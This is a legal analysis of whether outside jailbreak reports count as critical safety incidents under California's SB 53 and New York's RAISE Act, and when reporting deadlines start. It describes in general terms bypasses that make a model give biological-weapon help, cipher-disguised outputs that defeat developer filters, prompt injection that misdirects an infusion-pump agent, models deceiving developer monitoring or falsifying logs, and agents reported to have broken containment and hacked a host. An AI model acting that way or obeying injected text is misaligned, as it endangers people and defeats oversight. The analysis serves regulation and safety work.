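# When an outside jailbreak report starts the reporting deadline under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

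## The two laws and the outside reports that reach developers

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) require the companies behind the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Companies have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. Both laws also impose a separate 24-hour duty for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature explained that public authorities need prompt word of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

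Outside academics and hobbyists test AI models for weaknesses and write to the developer when they find one. Neither law has a specific rule on whether such a message starts the reporting deadline.

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a widely used model give expert help with a biological weapon, which it would normally refuse to do. On Monday morning she submits the prompt and a transcript through the developer's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding faults. As far as she knows, nobody else has found the prompt and nobody has come to harm. Does the 15-day period begin when she submits the report, when someone at the company first reads it on Wednesday, or when an engineer gets the prompt to work the following week?

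Under both laws, the reporting deadline starts only if something has happened that counts as a critical safety incident and the developer knows enough about it.

Small changes to the facts separate the question of whether an incident has occurred from the question of whether the developer knows about it. If the engineers try the prompt on Monday afternoon and it works every time, the developer knows a great deal about the bypass, but it has something to report only if a working bypass with no known victim is a critical safety incident. SB 53 lists four kinds of incident, three of which involve death, injury or other harm and one a model that deceives its own developer. It is open to argument whether the researcher's finding fits any of them. Suppose instead that the developer gets an anonymous email, with no prompt attached, claiming that a group has used the model to make a pathogen and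 that more than fifty people are dead. If the claim is true, an incident has almost certainly occurred, but the developer has only a stranger's word for it. The question is then whether the developer knows enough to start the deadline. California counts its 15 days from "discovering" the incident, a word that the Legislature left undefined. New York, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), counts 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has.

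A jailbreak, or safeguard bypass, is an input or method that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to block. A flaw report is an outsider's message telling a developer that a model or its safeguards fail in some way, and a jailbreak claim is one kind of flaw report. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for valid flaw reports under published terms, a practice AI companies adopted from software security. None of these terms appears in SB 53. Its reporting section covers incidents, and the only outsider it mentions is "a member of the public".

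### Who has to report

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A foundation model is one that its developer trained on a broad data set and designed for general output, and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The operation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it later.

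Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Every frontier developer must report incidents, and a committee analysis for the California Assembly described the duty the same way, but the civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers.

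Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the group includes five to eight companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Brookings did not show how it arrived at the range, and more companies could have a duty to report incidents, because that duty has no revenue test.

For the researcher with the biological-weapon prompt, it matters which model she tested. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving foundation models below its training-compute threshold, so the same prompt could matter legally on a company's flagship model but not on its smaller, cheaper one. She may be unable to tell whether a model is above the threshold, because developers often don't disclose their training compute. The Legislature seems to have seen this problem, since it directed the California Department of Technology, which must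 recommend updates to the definitions every year, to aim for ones that people other than the developer can verify. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

A software firm does not become a frontier developer merely by building a product on someone else's frontier model. If someone finds a jailbreak in that firm's product and reports it to the firm, the report has not reached a company with a reporting deadline. The developer that trained the model may hear of the jailbreak later or never.

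New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. According to a summary by the insurance publisher IRMI, the Act covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in whole or in part in New York. SB 53 has no similar geographic clause. The difference is unlikely to matter much for a model on general sale across the United States, and its developer should expect both laws to apply.

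### When the laws apply, and to which office

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Developers report to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating with lawmakers for a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that revises a newly passed law. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lawmakers introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, the second chamber passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment shows that it repealed the article the 2025 law had created and replaced it with a new one, which introduced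 the compute and revenue thresholds. Descriptions of the RAISE Act from 2025 are therefore unreliable guides to the current law.

The final version of the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Reports will go to a new office within the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Until then, a flaw report can start only California's reporting period. Section 1422 has no transition rule for incidents that developers learn about in the last days of December 2026. If a developer already has the relevant facts on December 31, it is unclear whether it would owe New York a report by January 3 or none at all. If a developer first determines in January that an incident has occurred, New York's 72-hour period can run from that determination.

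As of the end of November 2026, no later bill, federal statute or court order appears to have changed either reporting duty. California's 15-day period was still in force that month, when an expert panel convened by Newsom recommended cutting it to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The federal proposals that Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie reviewed had not become law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws had not yet produced a court ruling on preemption. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new substantive incident-reporting obligations on AI developers, although one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting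 more protective state laws stand.

### How an outside claim arrives

SB 53 requires a developer that deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model to publish a transparency report that includes a way for a natural person to communicate with the developer. An ordinary email address would seem to satisfy this requirement. The law does not specify who must read the messages or how soon, and the researcher in the example has no right to an acknowledgement. A large developer must, however, give employees who work on critical safety risks an anonymous internal channel for certain serious concerns, and must send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation.

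A bounty programme is usually more orderly than a general inbox because its terms set out which models and failures qualify. But those terms are a private arrangement about payment, so rejecting a submission because the model was out of scope, or because somebody else sent the same prompt last month, has no bearing on whether an incident has occurred. The earlier submission may even show that the developer has known about the prompt for longer than it seemed. Some companies hire an outside platform to run the programme, and its staff may read a submission before anybody at the developer does. Neither state's reporting section addresses whether a platform's knowledge counts as the developer's.

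Some researchers publish their findings in a preprint or social media thread rather than go through the company, either because they distrust the bounty terms or because the company has ignored them. The developer's security team may see the post within the hour, or the developer may first hear of it two weeks later, when a journalist calls the press office. An inbox records when a message arrived, but the date a developer learned of a public post has to be worked out from other evidence.

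The last route goes around the developer altogether. SB 53 directs Cal OES to set up a mechanism through which "a frontier developer or a member of the public" can report a critical safety incident, and the office runs one: Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal that takes confidential submissions from both. The law prescribes four items for a report:

- the date of the incident
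- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a frontier model

These items suit someone who already knows that an incident has happened. The researcher would struggle with the second, since she has a prompt and a transcript and nobody has been harmed. The Governor of California's (2025) signing announcement described the channel as one for reporting "potential" critical safety incidents, which would suit her better, but the statute's description of the channel does not include that word.

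Cal OES must review the reports that developers submit, but it only "may review" those from the public, so a public report may go unread. The discretion is understandable, because a portal open to everyone will collect many minor complaints along with the rare serious warning, and a small staff has to choose among them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the triage of incident information among the design choices that California makes at the start of implementation. Beginning on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, so public reports that it hasn't reviewed may not be reflected there.

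SB 53 lets Cal OES pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not require it to tell the developer. It also exempts the reports from the state's public records law, so the developer could not count on getting one through a records request. The developer may therefore learn nothing from a report filed only with Cal OES, in which case the 15 days have presumably not begun. A researcher who wants the developer to know has to write to it as well.

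New York's DFS office must set up the same kind of channel, with the same four items and the same freedom to leave public reports unreviewed. The office can also issue regulations to implement the RAISE Act, including additional reporting requirements, whereas SB 53 provides for Cal OES regulations only to recognise federal reporting rules as equivalent. New York could use such regulations to specify how developers should treat claims from outsiders. In California, that clarification would more likely have to come from the Legislature or a court.

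## Whether bypassing a model's safeguards is a critical safety incident

The researcher's submission shows that a widely used model will give expert help with a biological weapon if somebody asks in the right way. Most people would call that a serious safety failure. But SB 53 has no duty to report safety failures as such. Developers must report critical safety incidents, and the California Legislature limited that term to four kinds of event:

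- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

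None of the four categories mentions jailbreaks, failed safeguards or a model that answers a question it should refuse. The categories for model weights, catastrophic risk and loss of control all require harm, and the researcher knows of none. The deception category doesn't require harm, but it covers a model that works against its developer, and in an ordinary jailbreak the user is the one doing that. Her finding therefore seems to fit none of the categories, and the developer would have nothing to report even after its engineers had confirmed that the prompt works.

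That answer is fairly secure for her case but less so for others, because the Legislature left several key phrases undefined. Cal OES's reporting page links to the bill but offers no guidance on what counts as an incident.

### Catastrophic risk

Two of the four categories depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which has several parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes property losses above $1 billion. In that incident the model must be doing one of three things:

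- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

The researcher's prompt meets much of this definition. It gets the model to give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and if many people could use it, a death toll above 50 may be a foreseeable and material risk. But even if the developer's own staff agree, the reporting duty applies only to harm that results from the risk, and none has occurred so far.

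The list of model conduct also excludes some misuse even when it kills people. Suppose a user jailbreaks a model to plan a truck bombing with fertiliser, and 80 people die. A conventional explosive is not ordinarily a chemical weapon. A human planned and carried out the attack, so the model did not act without human oversight, and it did what its user asked. Unless a court treated the jailbreak itself as an evasion of the developer's control, the deaths would not count as harm from a catastrophic risk, however much the model helped. Similarly, the more closely a person directs a jailbroken model during a cyberattack, the harder it is to show that the model acted without meaningful supervision.

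### Information that is already public

SB 53 excludes three sources of risk from the definition of catastrophic risk. The first is lawful activity of the federal government. The second is harm that a model causes in combination with other software when the model did not materially contribute, which could matter if an attacker used a jailbroken model alongside ordinary hacking tools. The third, and the most likely to come up after a jailbreak report, is information publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Legislature's final week of work on the bill, lists this third exclusion among the changes lawmakers accepted to answer opponents' concerns.

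An engineer who receives the researcher's transcript would have to compare it with textbooks, papers and websites. The exclusion applies if the model merely repeated a passage from a published manual. The case is harder if every fact in the answer is public but nobody had previously combined those facts into ordered steps and explained what to do when a step fails. Such a plan probably falls outside the exclusion because the form of the information is part of the test, though biologists could easily disagree about what counts as "substantially similar".

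Because the public source must be something other than a foundation model, a developer cannot argue that its model's answer is harmless because a rival's model gives the same one. If someone posts the transcript on a forum, however, the forum is such a source on a literal reading, and the leak would help the developer. A court would more likely look at where the information originated, but the text is ambiguous.

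The exclusion applies only to catastrophic risk, so it can remove an event from the catastrophic-risk and deception categories but not from the other two. For example, if someone steals a model's weights and a person is injured as a result, it doesn't matter whether the information involved was publicly available.

### How much harm is enough

The anonymous email claimed that more than fifty people had died, which would be a large enough event on any reading. Suppose instead that a group uses the researcher's prompt to make a toxin, releases it in a concert hall, and kills 12 people. Do those deaths count as harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk?

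The argument for no starts with the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. On this reading, the risk materializes only when harm on that scale occurs, so 12 deaths would not qualify. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the term similarly, describing catastrophic risks as "those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage".

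The argument for yes rests on the words "harm resulting from". If materialization already meant mass casualties, the Legislature would have had little reason to mention harm resulting from it. The phrase makes more sense if the risk materializes when the group releases the toxin and the harm is whatever follows. Before the release, there was a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties, even if good ventilation or a half-empty hall kept the actual number lower.

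*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary of the signed law, describes the category simply as the materialization of a catastrophic risk and does not address scale.

The reading that requires more than 50 casualties is closer to ordinary usage, and a developer could defend it. But it has strange results, since an attack that killed exactly 50 people with a jailbroken model's help would not qualify, while a loss of control that broke one person's wrist would. The lower reading sets no minimum, so a developer would have to estimate after every small attack how bad it might have been. On credible news of the 12 deaths, a cautious developer would report and let Cal OES decide what to do with the information.

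The stricter reading could also exclude some attacks that injure many people. The injuries must be serious, so 60 people treated for coughs would not be enough. They must arise from a single incident, so a developer would not have to add 30 victims in March to 30 in June merely because both attackers used the same prompt. A developer might argue that an attack was not foreseeable, but that would be a weak argument for a large developer, since SB 53 requires it to publish how it assesses whether its models could pose catastrophic risks.

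Neither reading brings in the researcher's prompt, because both need some harm.

### Access to the model's weights

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that help determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. An ordinary jailbreak doesn't change the weights or give the researcher access to them. The researcher types text into a product, and the same weights that usually produce a refusal produce an answer.

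Fine-tuning is a closer case. Some developers let customers train a model further on their own examples, and a customer can use that service to remove the model's refusals, producing a set of altered weights. If the developer's terms forbid that use, the customer has arguably made an unauthorized modification, though the developer could reply that it authorized the modification and the customer misused it. Either way, the category covers only events that result in death or bodily injury.

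A minor injury to one person meets that requirement, but property loss does not. If an outsider used a jailbreak to make a company's internal assistant copy out the weights, then sold them for $2 billion, the theft would not fall within this category until it led to an injury.

The omission of property loss from SB 53's incident-reporting definition of critical safety incident looks deliberate, or at least hard to overcome by interpretation, because the Legislature included it in the law's other definition of the term. That definition, in the part of the Labor Code that protects employees who raise concerns, adds damage to or loss of property to the weights category. It also covers all foundation models rather than only frontier models. It helps identify which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, and does not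 widen what developers must report.

### Loss of control

SB 53 does not define "loss of control", the category where a broad reading would change the most. A developer controls its model partly through safeguards, so one could say that it loses control of what the model produces when a user defeats them. On that reading, any jailbreak that led to a single bodily injury would be a critical safety incident, including one in which a teenager talked a chatbot past its self-harm safeguards and then injured himself.

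That reading fits badly with the rest of the definition. Under it, an attack that used a jailbroken model and injured even one person would count as a loss of control, so the catastrophic-risk category in the line before, with its threshold of more than 50 casualties, would add little in cases of misuse.

The Legislature's findings at the start of the act weakly support the same reading. They refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Hacking and biological attacks sound like malicious uses and loss of control sounds like a malfunction, but the sentence doesn't expressly pair them. Other wording in the act hints at the opposite reading. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading" control, which is something the model does, while the incident category refers only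 to loss of control, which someone else's act could cause.

The phrase fits some attacks on AI agents much better than it fits ordinary jailbreaks. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending email or operating software, as well as produce text. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, a method called prompt injection. Suppose a hospital lets an agent manage infusion pumps, and hidden instructions in a supplier's file make it give a patient the wrong dose. Neither the developer nor the hospital then controls the model. If the patient is injured, there is a good argument that the developer has an incident to report. If a researcher finds the weakness first and nobody is injured, the developer has no incident to report.

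A loss of control that injures no one does not fall into this category. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the state said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

### Deceiving the developer

Only the deception category can cover an event that causes no harm. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

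In most jailbreaks, the user deceives the model, and nothing the model does is aimed at the developer. The user might falsely claim to be a vaccine researcher with a government licence, and the model responds as if this were true.

Some jailbreaks are harder to classify. A user may tell the model to write its answer in a cipher, or to replace chemical names with code words, so that the developer's filter does not recognise it. The model is then disguising its own output in a way that defeats the developer's monitoring. If the disguised text contains expert help with a biological weapon, it may also demonstrate increased catastrophic risk. Among bypasses that cause no harm, these have the strongest case for being critical safety incidents.

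The argument against treating the bypass as a critical safety incident is that the user chose the disguise and the model followed an instruction. The words "to subvert" suggest a purpose, and the purpose was the user's. This seems the better view, but SB 53 doesn't say that the model must act on its own initiative. The case for an incident would be stronger if the user asked only for the information and the model added the disguise itself. The developer should look carefully at any transcript that shows this.

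A "materially increased" risk must be measured against some baseline, and the natural one is the developer's previous understanding of the model. If the developer already knew from its own tests that the model hides reasoning from monitors, a new example might not add much. The developer therefore has some room to discount repeated findings, although an example from outside a test may show that behaviour previously seen only in the laboratory also occurs in ordinary use.

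### Whether an outsider's test counts as an evaluation

Suppose the researcher tried to make the model deceive its monitors and succeeded. The definition excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but an outsider's experiment may or may not qualify as an evaluation.

The definition does not limit evaluations to those that a developer conducts or commissions. Elsewhere, the Legislature recognised that outsiders evaluate models. Large developers must disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, and giving a model to a third party primarily for evaluation does not count as deploying it. A structured experiment by an academic would therefore probably fall within the exclusion, even if the developer did not know about it.

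The argument on the other side is that in those provisions the developer has involved the outsider or supplied the model, and the exclusion presumably exists so that developers don't have to report the results of tests they set up. A hobbyist who provokes a chatbot on its public website is using the deployed product, much as a malicious user would. It is unclear whether that is an evaluation or just use, and the answer might depend on whether she had a plan, recorded what she did or meant to measure anything.

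The exclusion is also limited to evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception that subverts controls or monitoring. A bounty programme that pays for biological-weapon jailbreaks tests whether the model will answer harmful questions. If a researcher takes part and the model, unprompted, writes a false entry in a log that the developer uses for monitoring, the exclusion would not apply, because the evaluation was not designed to elicit deception. The distinction makes some sense, since unprompted deception is better evidence of how a model will behave in use.

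It also means the researcher's purpose can decide whether there is an incident. If two people sent the developer the same transcript, one event might be exempt and the other reportable. The developer may need to ask each person what they were trying to do.

### New York's definition

The amended RAISE Act uses California's definitions almost word for word. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* describes the term catastrophic risk as copied from SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also treats the two definitions as the same. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) bears this out for critical safety incidents too. Compared clause by clause:

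| Clause | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk: casualties and damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Same, with the numbers in words only |
| Catastrophic risk: three kinds of model conduct | Weapons help, unsupervised cyberattack or crime, evading control | Same |
| Catastrophic risk: three exclusions | Public information, lawful federal activity, no material contribution | Same |
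| Incident: weights | Must result in death or bodily injury | Same |
| Incident: catastrophic risk | Harm resulting from its materialization | Same |
| Incident: loss of control | Must cause death or bodily injury | Same |
| Incident: deception of the developer | No harm required; evaluation exclusion | Same |
| Loss of equity value | Not property damage | Same |

These clauses otherwise differ only in numbering, punctuation and an added "or" before the last item in each list. Every doubt about California's wording therefore also applies to New York's, and a harmless jailbreak seems to fall outside both definitions.

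The surrounding provisions do differ. New York defines a "person" as an individual or nongovernmental organization, so a government body that trained a frontier model would not be a frontier developer there. SB 53's chapter on frontier models does not define the word. New York also exempts its accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, along with the Empire AI consortium, a public-private research partnership, and its associated institute. None of this changes a company's duties when a professor reports a jailbreak to it, because the exemption applies only to the university's duties.

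Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state law does not apply outside the state, so SB 53's lack of a territorial clause may matter less than it seems. Unlike California, New York does not encourage reports of incidents involving smaller models. It also has no second, wider definition for employee protection, because the amendment removed the employee protections in the original RAISE Act.

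New York's findings differ from California's in ways that could affect interpretation. They appear in the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the Assembly companion to the amendment. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the Assembly substituted the Senate bill for A. 9449, and the Governor signed the Senate bill as chapter 96. New York's findings still warn that advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, but they leave out California's reference to malicious uses and malfunctions and the examples that follow, which leaves one fewer clue to how loss of control should be interpreted in New York. California's findings also refer to reporting that lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond", whereas New York's mention only monitoring.

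### Five versions of the researcher's case

The table applies the shared definition to five sets of facts. It covers only whether an incident has occurred, not whether the developer knows enough to start a reporting period.

| What has happened | Is it a critical safety incident? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider sends an unverified screenshot that appears to show a bypass | No, even if the screenshot is genuine | Evidence of injury, or of a model deceiving its developer |
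| Engineers reproduce the bypass and know of no misuse | Probably not | Somebody has already caused harm with it, or the model itself disguised its output to defeat monitoring |
| Someone used the bypass to try to make a weapon and failed | Probably not, if nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged | An injury during the attempt, if the 50-casualty threshold does not apply to actual harm |
| An attacker used the bypass in an attack that injured 60 people | Yes, if the attack fits the definition of catastrophic risk and more than 50 injuries were serious | A conventional weapon, publicly available information, or a trivial contribution by the model |
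| An outsider correctly reports that the model deceived the developer's monitoring | Possibly, with no harm at all | A test designed to elicit the deception, or no material increase in catastrophic risk |

Reproducing the prompt confirms that the bypass works, but a working bypass does not by itself fall into any of the four categories of critical safety incident. Nor does a severity rating make it an incident, even if an engineer rates the prompt as the worst the company has ever received.

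A failed attempt is the most uncomfortable case. If the police arrest the group and find the researcher's prompt on a laptop and a half-made toxin, the developer has strong evidence that someone tried to use its model for mass murder. A public authority would surely want to know that, but an arrest before anyone is hurt leaves no harm to report. If one of the group had poisoned himself while making the toxin, the developer would have to decide whether his injury was harm from a catastrophic risk that had materialized. On the lower reading it could be, because the relevant model conduct includes helping to create a weapon as well as helping to release one.

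In the attack with 60 victims, the developer also has to establish how much the model contributed. Suppose the attacker used a chemical weapon, spent ten minutes with the jailbroken model and took the rest of his method from a published manual. The model may not have materially contributed to the harm, and the exclusion for publicly available information may apply. If the model instead solved a production problem he had been stuck on for months, it did materially contribute and the exclusion does not apply. The developer needs chat logs and expert judgement about chemistry to tell these cases apart, and an outside report is unlikely to contain them.

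The monitoring case also has an evidence problem, because an outsider usually sees the model's replies but not the developer's monitoring systems. A reply saying that the model is hiding something could be deception, or it could be the sort of text the outsider's prompts encouraged. Only the developer's logs would show whether a control had failed.

### The argument for a wider reading

The strongest textual support for treating a serious bypass as an incident, even if it has caused no harm, is an instruction near the end of SB 53 that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". According to the California Legislature's findings, those purposes include alerting policymakers to serious risks as well as harms, and enabling the government to respond if advanced capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public". Expert help with a biological weapon, available to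 anyone who has the right prompt, is a good example. If the state learns of the bypass only after an attack, it has lost the chance to prepare hospitals or warn other developers whose models might have the same weakness.

A supporter of this view can add that the Legislature did not require harm for every kind of incident. It listed deception without that requirement, presumably because a model that evades its developer's monitoring is dangerous even before it harms anyone. A working bypass of biological safeguards could be just as dangerous. Where the text is ambiguous, as with "loss of control" or jailbreaks that make the model disguise its output, a court should therefore read it to require reporting.

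The Legislature wrote that critical safety incident "means any of the following", which makes the list complete. The word "includes" would have given a court more freedom. Liberal construction is a respectable argument for choosing between two plausible meanings of "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", but a bypass with no victim and no damage involves no harm under either meaning. To cover such a bypass, a court would have to add a fifth category.

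The bill's history also supports the narrower reading. Earlier versions had broader categories, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that amendments limited some of them to incidents that "actually result in harm". Lawmakers who had just narrowed the definition probably did not expect a general clause about interpretation to widen it again. A court might also hesitate to fine a company up to $1 million for failing to report an event that the definition does not list.

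Even under a narrow reading of "critical safety incident", SB 53 can still apply to harmless bypasses. It prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. If a developer has published a claim that its biological safeguards resist all known jailbreaks, repeating the claim would be hard to defend once its engineers have reproduced the researcher's jailbreak. A large developer must also comply with its own published safety framework. If it has committed there to a particular response when safeguards fail, ignoring the jailbreak could be a violation even though no incident report was due.

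Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 amended to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise confidential information. The proposal concerns models that break into other people's systems, so it is little help in deciding how to classify a jailbreak. It does suggest that OpenAI, which has a close interest in the law, sees new legislation rather than a broad reading of the current text as the way to cover serious events without casualties.

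The closing provisions of New York's amendment lack a liberal-construction clause like California's, which makes the wider reading harder to sustain there. But New York may not need that reading, because the DFS office can add reporting requirements by regulation. Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) includes information after a critical safety incident in a non-exhaustive list of what the office could require. The office could try to require developers to report verified bypasses of biological safeguards as a separate class of event, without claiming that they are critical safety incidents. A developer might challenge the rule as a way around the statutory definition, and the office would have to argue that its power to add requirements extends to events the Legislature left out.

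## What a developer must know before the 15-day or 72-hour period begins

From here on, this report assumes that a critical safety incident has happened. Someone has seriously injured 60 people with a chemical weapon made using a jailbroken model, and the developer first hears about the jailbreak from an outsider. Both laws now require the developer to report the incident. How much must the developer know before the reporting period begins?

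In California the answer depends on the undefined verb in SB 53's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces: the developer must report "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident". There are at least four ways to read "discovering". The developer might discover an incident when:

- an outsider's claim reaches it (receipt)
- it knows the facts that make the event a critical safety incident, even if nobody there has applied the legal definition yet (knowledge of the facts)
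- it concludes, after checking, that the facts meet the definition (confirmed conclusion)
- reasonable inquiry would have revealed the facts, whether or not it made the inquiry (constructive knowledge)

Under the enacted text, the 15 days run from discovery. One of the California Legislature's analyses of the bill gives another version, in which the report is due within 15 days "of the incident", though the analyst was probably just being brief. Under that wording, a developer that first heard about an attack a month after it happened would already have missed the deadline.

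### Receipt of the claim

Counting from receipt leaves little room to argue about the date, because an email has a timestamp. A developer also couldn't gain time by leaving the message in a queue. The state would hear soonest under this rule, which fits a finding in *California SB 53* (2025), the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the act, that incident reporting makes it possible to monitor the effects of AI after its release.

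It strains the word "discover" to say that a developer has discovered an incident as soon as it receives a report of one. If a neighbour phones to say that your kitchen is on fire and you think he is joking, you haven't discovered a fire, even if there is one. The rest of the section also counts against this reading. A developer's report must include the date of the incident and the reasons it qualifies, and a developer that has just received a prompt and a transcript can supply neither. The Legislature also used the phrase "discovers information about a critical safety incident" for what a developer learns after its initial report, but not for the start of the 15 days.

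If the 15 days ran from receipt of the researcher's report, the deadline would sometimes pass before the developer knew of an attack. Suppose the researcher sends her prompt on March 1, and the developer learns on March 20 that an attacker used it in February. The developer's report would have been due on March 16. To protect itself, a developer would have to report every jailbreak claim it had not ruled out within two weeks, and Cal OES would have to read them all.

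The best argument for starting the period when a developer receives an outside report is that SB 53 lets the developer amend its initial report if it learns more. Lawmakers evidently expected some first reports to be incomplete. That is a good reason not to wait for all the facts, but a weaker reason to start the period before the developer knows of any incident, because a developer can only amend a report that already describes one.

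### Knowledge of the facts

People often discover things before they know what the law calls them. An accountant who finds that a colleague has been paying company money into his own account has discovered a theft, even if she needs a lawyer to name the crime. On this reading, the developer discovers the incident when it knows that its model helped to make the weapon and that the weapon injured 60 people. It then has 15 days to work out whether those facts meet the definition.

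The requirement to give reasons supports starting the period some time after the developer receives the outside report, but it doesn't clearly support waiting for a legal conclusion. It governs what the developer's own report must contain when the developer files it, and the developer may not need to know all of that on the first of the 15 days. Members of the public must include the same items in their reports, and the Legislature can't have expected them to finish a legal analysis before using the portal.

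This reading is weak because the definition has many parts, and the developer may learn at different times whether each is met. Suppose that on Monday it knows about the attack and the attacker's conversations with the model. On Thursday a chemist advises that the model supplied a step the attacker could not have found in a published manual. The following Tuesday a hospital confirms that more than 50 of the injuries were serious. If "the facts" means all of these, the reading hardly differs from waiting for a confirmed conclusion. If it means only the attack and the model's involvement, the reporting period will sometimes begin for an event that turns out not to qualify.

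A sensible middle course is to start the period on the day the developer knows enough that someone familiar with the definition would think it was probably met. SB 53 doesn't prescribe this test, but the test is compatible with both provisions, because the developer has some reasons to give from the start and can amend the report when the chemist or the hospital replies.

A company also has to work out whose knowledge counts. An engineer may know about the prompt, an abuse analyst about a suspicious account and a press officer about the attack, without having spoken to one another. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, but courts have disagreed about whether to combine what different employees know separately. Neither state's reporting section addresses this.

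### A confirmed conclusion

A developer can argue that the period doesn't begin until it concludes that an event is a "critical safety incident", because that is what it must discover, and the term has a long definition that may or may not apply. The requirement to give reasons fits this argument. So does fairness, since a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million and it can be unclear whether some events, such as an attack with 12 deaths, count. It seems harsh to hold that a company has discovered a reportable incident while its lawyers honestly disagree about whether it is one.

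Under this reading, the developer would control its own deadline. A company that sent such questions to a monthly committee would gain weeks, and one that never asked the question would never have a deadline. Lawmakers who wanted public authorities to be told promptly probably did not intend that. The 15-day period also counts against this reading, because it is a reasonable time to analyse known facts but a long time to fill in a four-item form once the analysis is done.

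The California Legislature could have started the period at "determining", as New York's lawmakers did the following year. The New York text is weak evidence of what California meant, though, because a different legislature wrote it later. Even so, a developer that spends a few days on a real legal doubt is in a better position than one that spends a month, and a court might well be lenient about the few days.

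### Constructive knowledge

Suppose the developer's staff never open the researcher's email, or read it and don't check whether anyone has used her prompt. If discovery requires actual knowledge, the 15 days don't start. If constructive knowledge is enough, they start on the day a reasonably careful developer would have connected her prompt to the attack.

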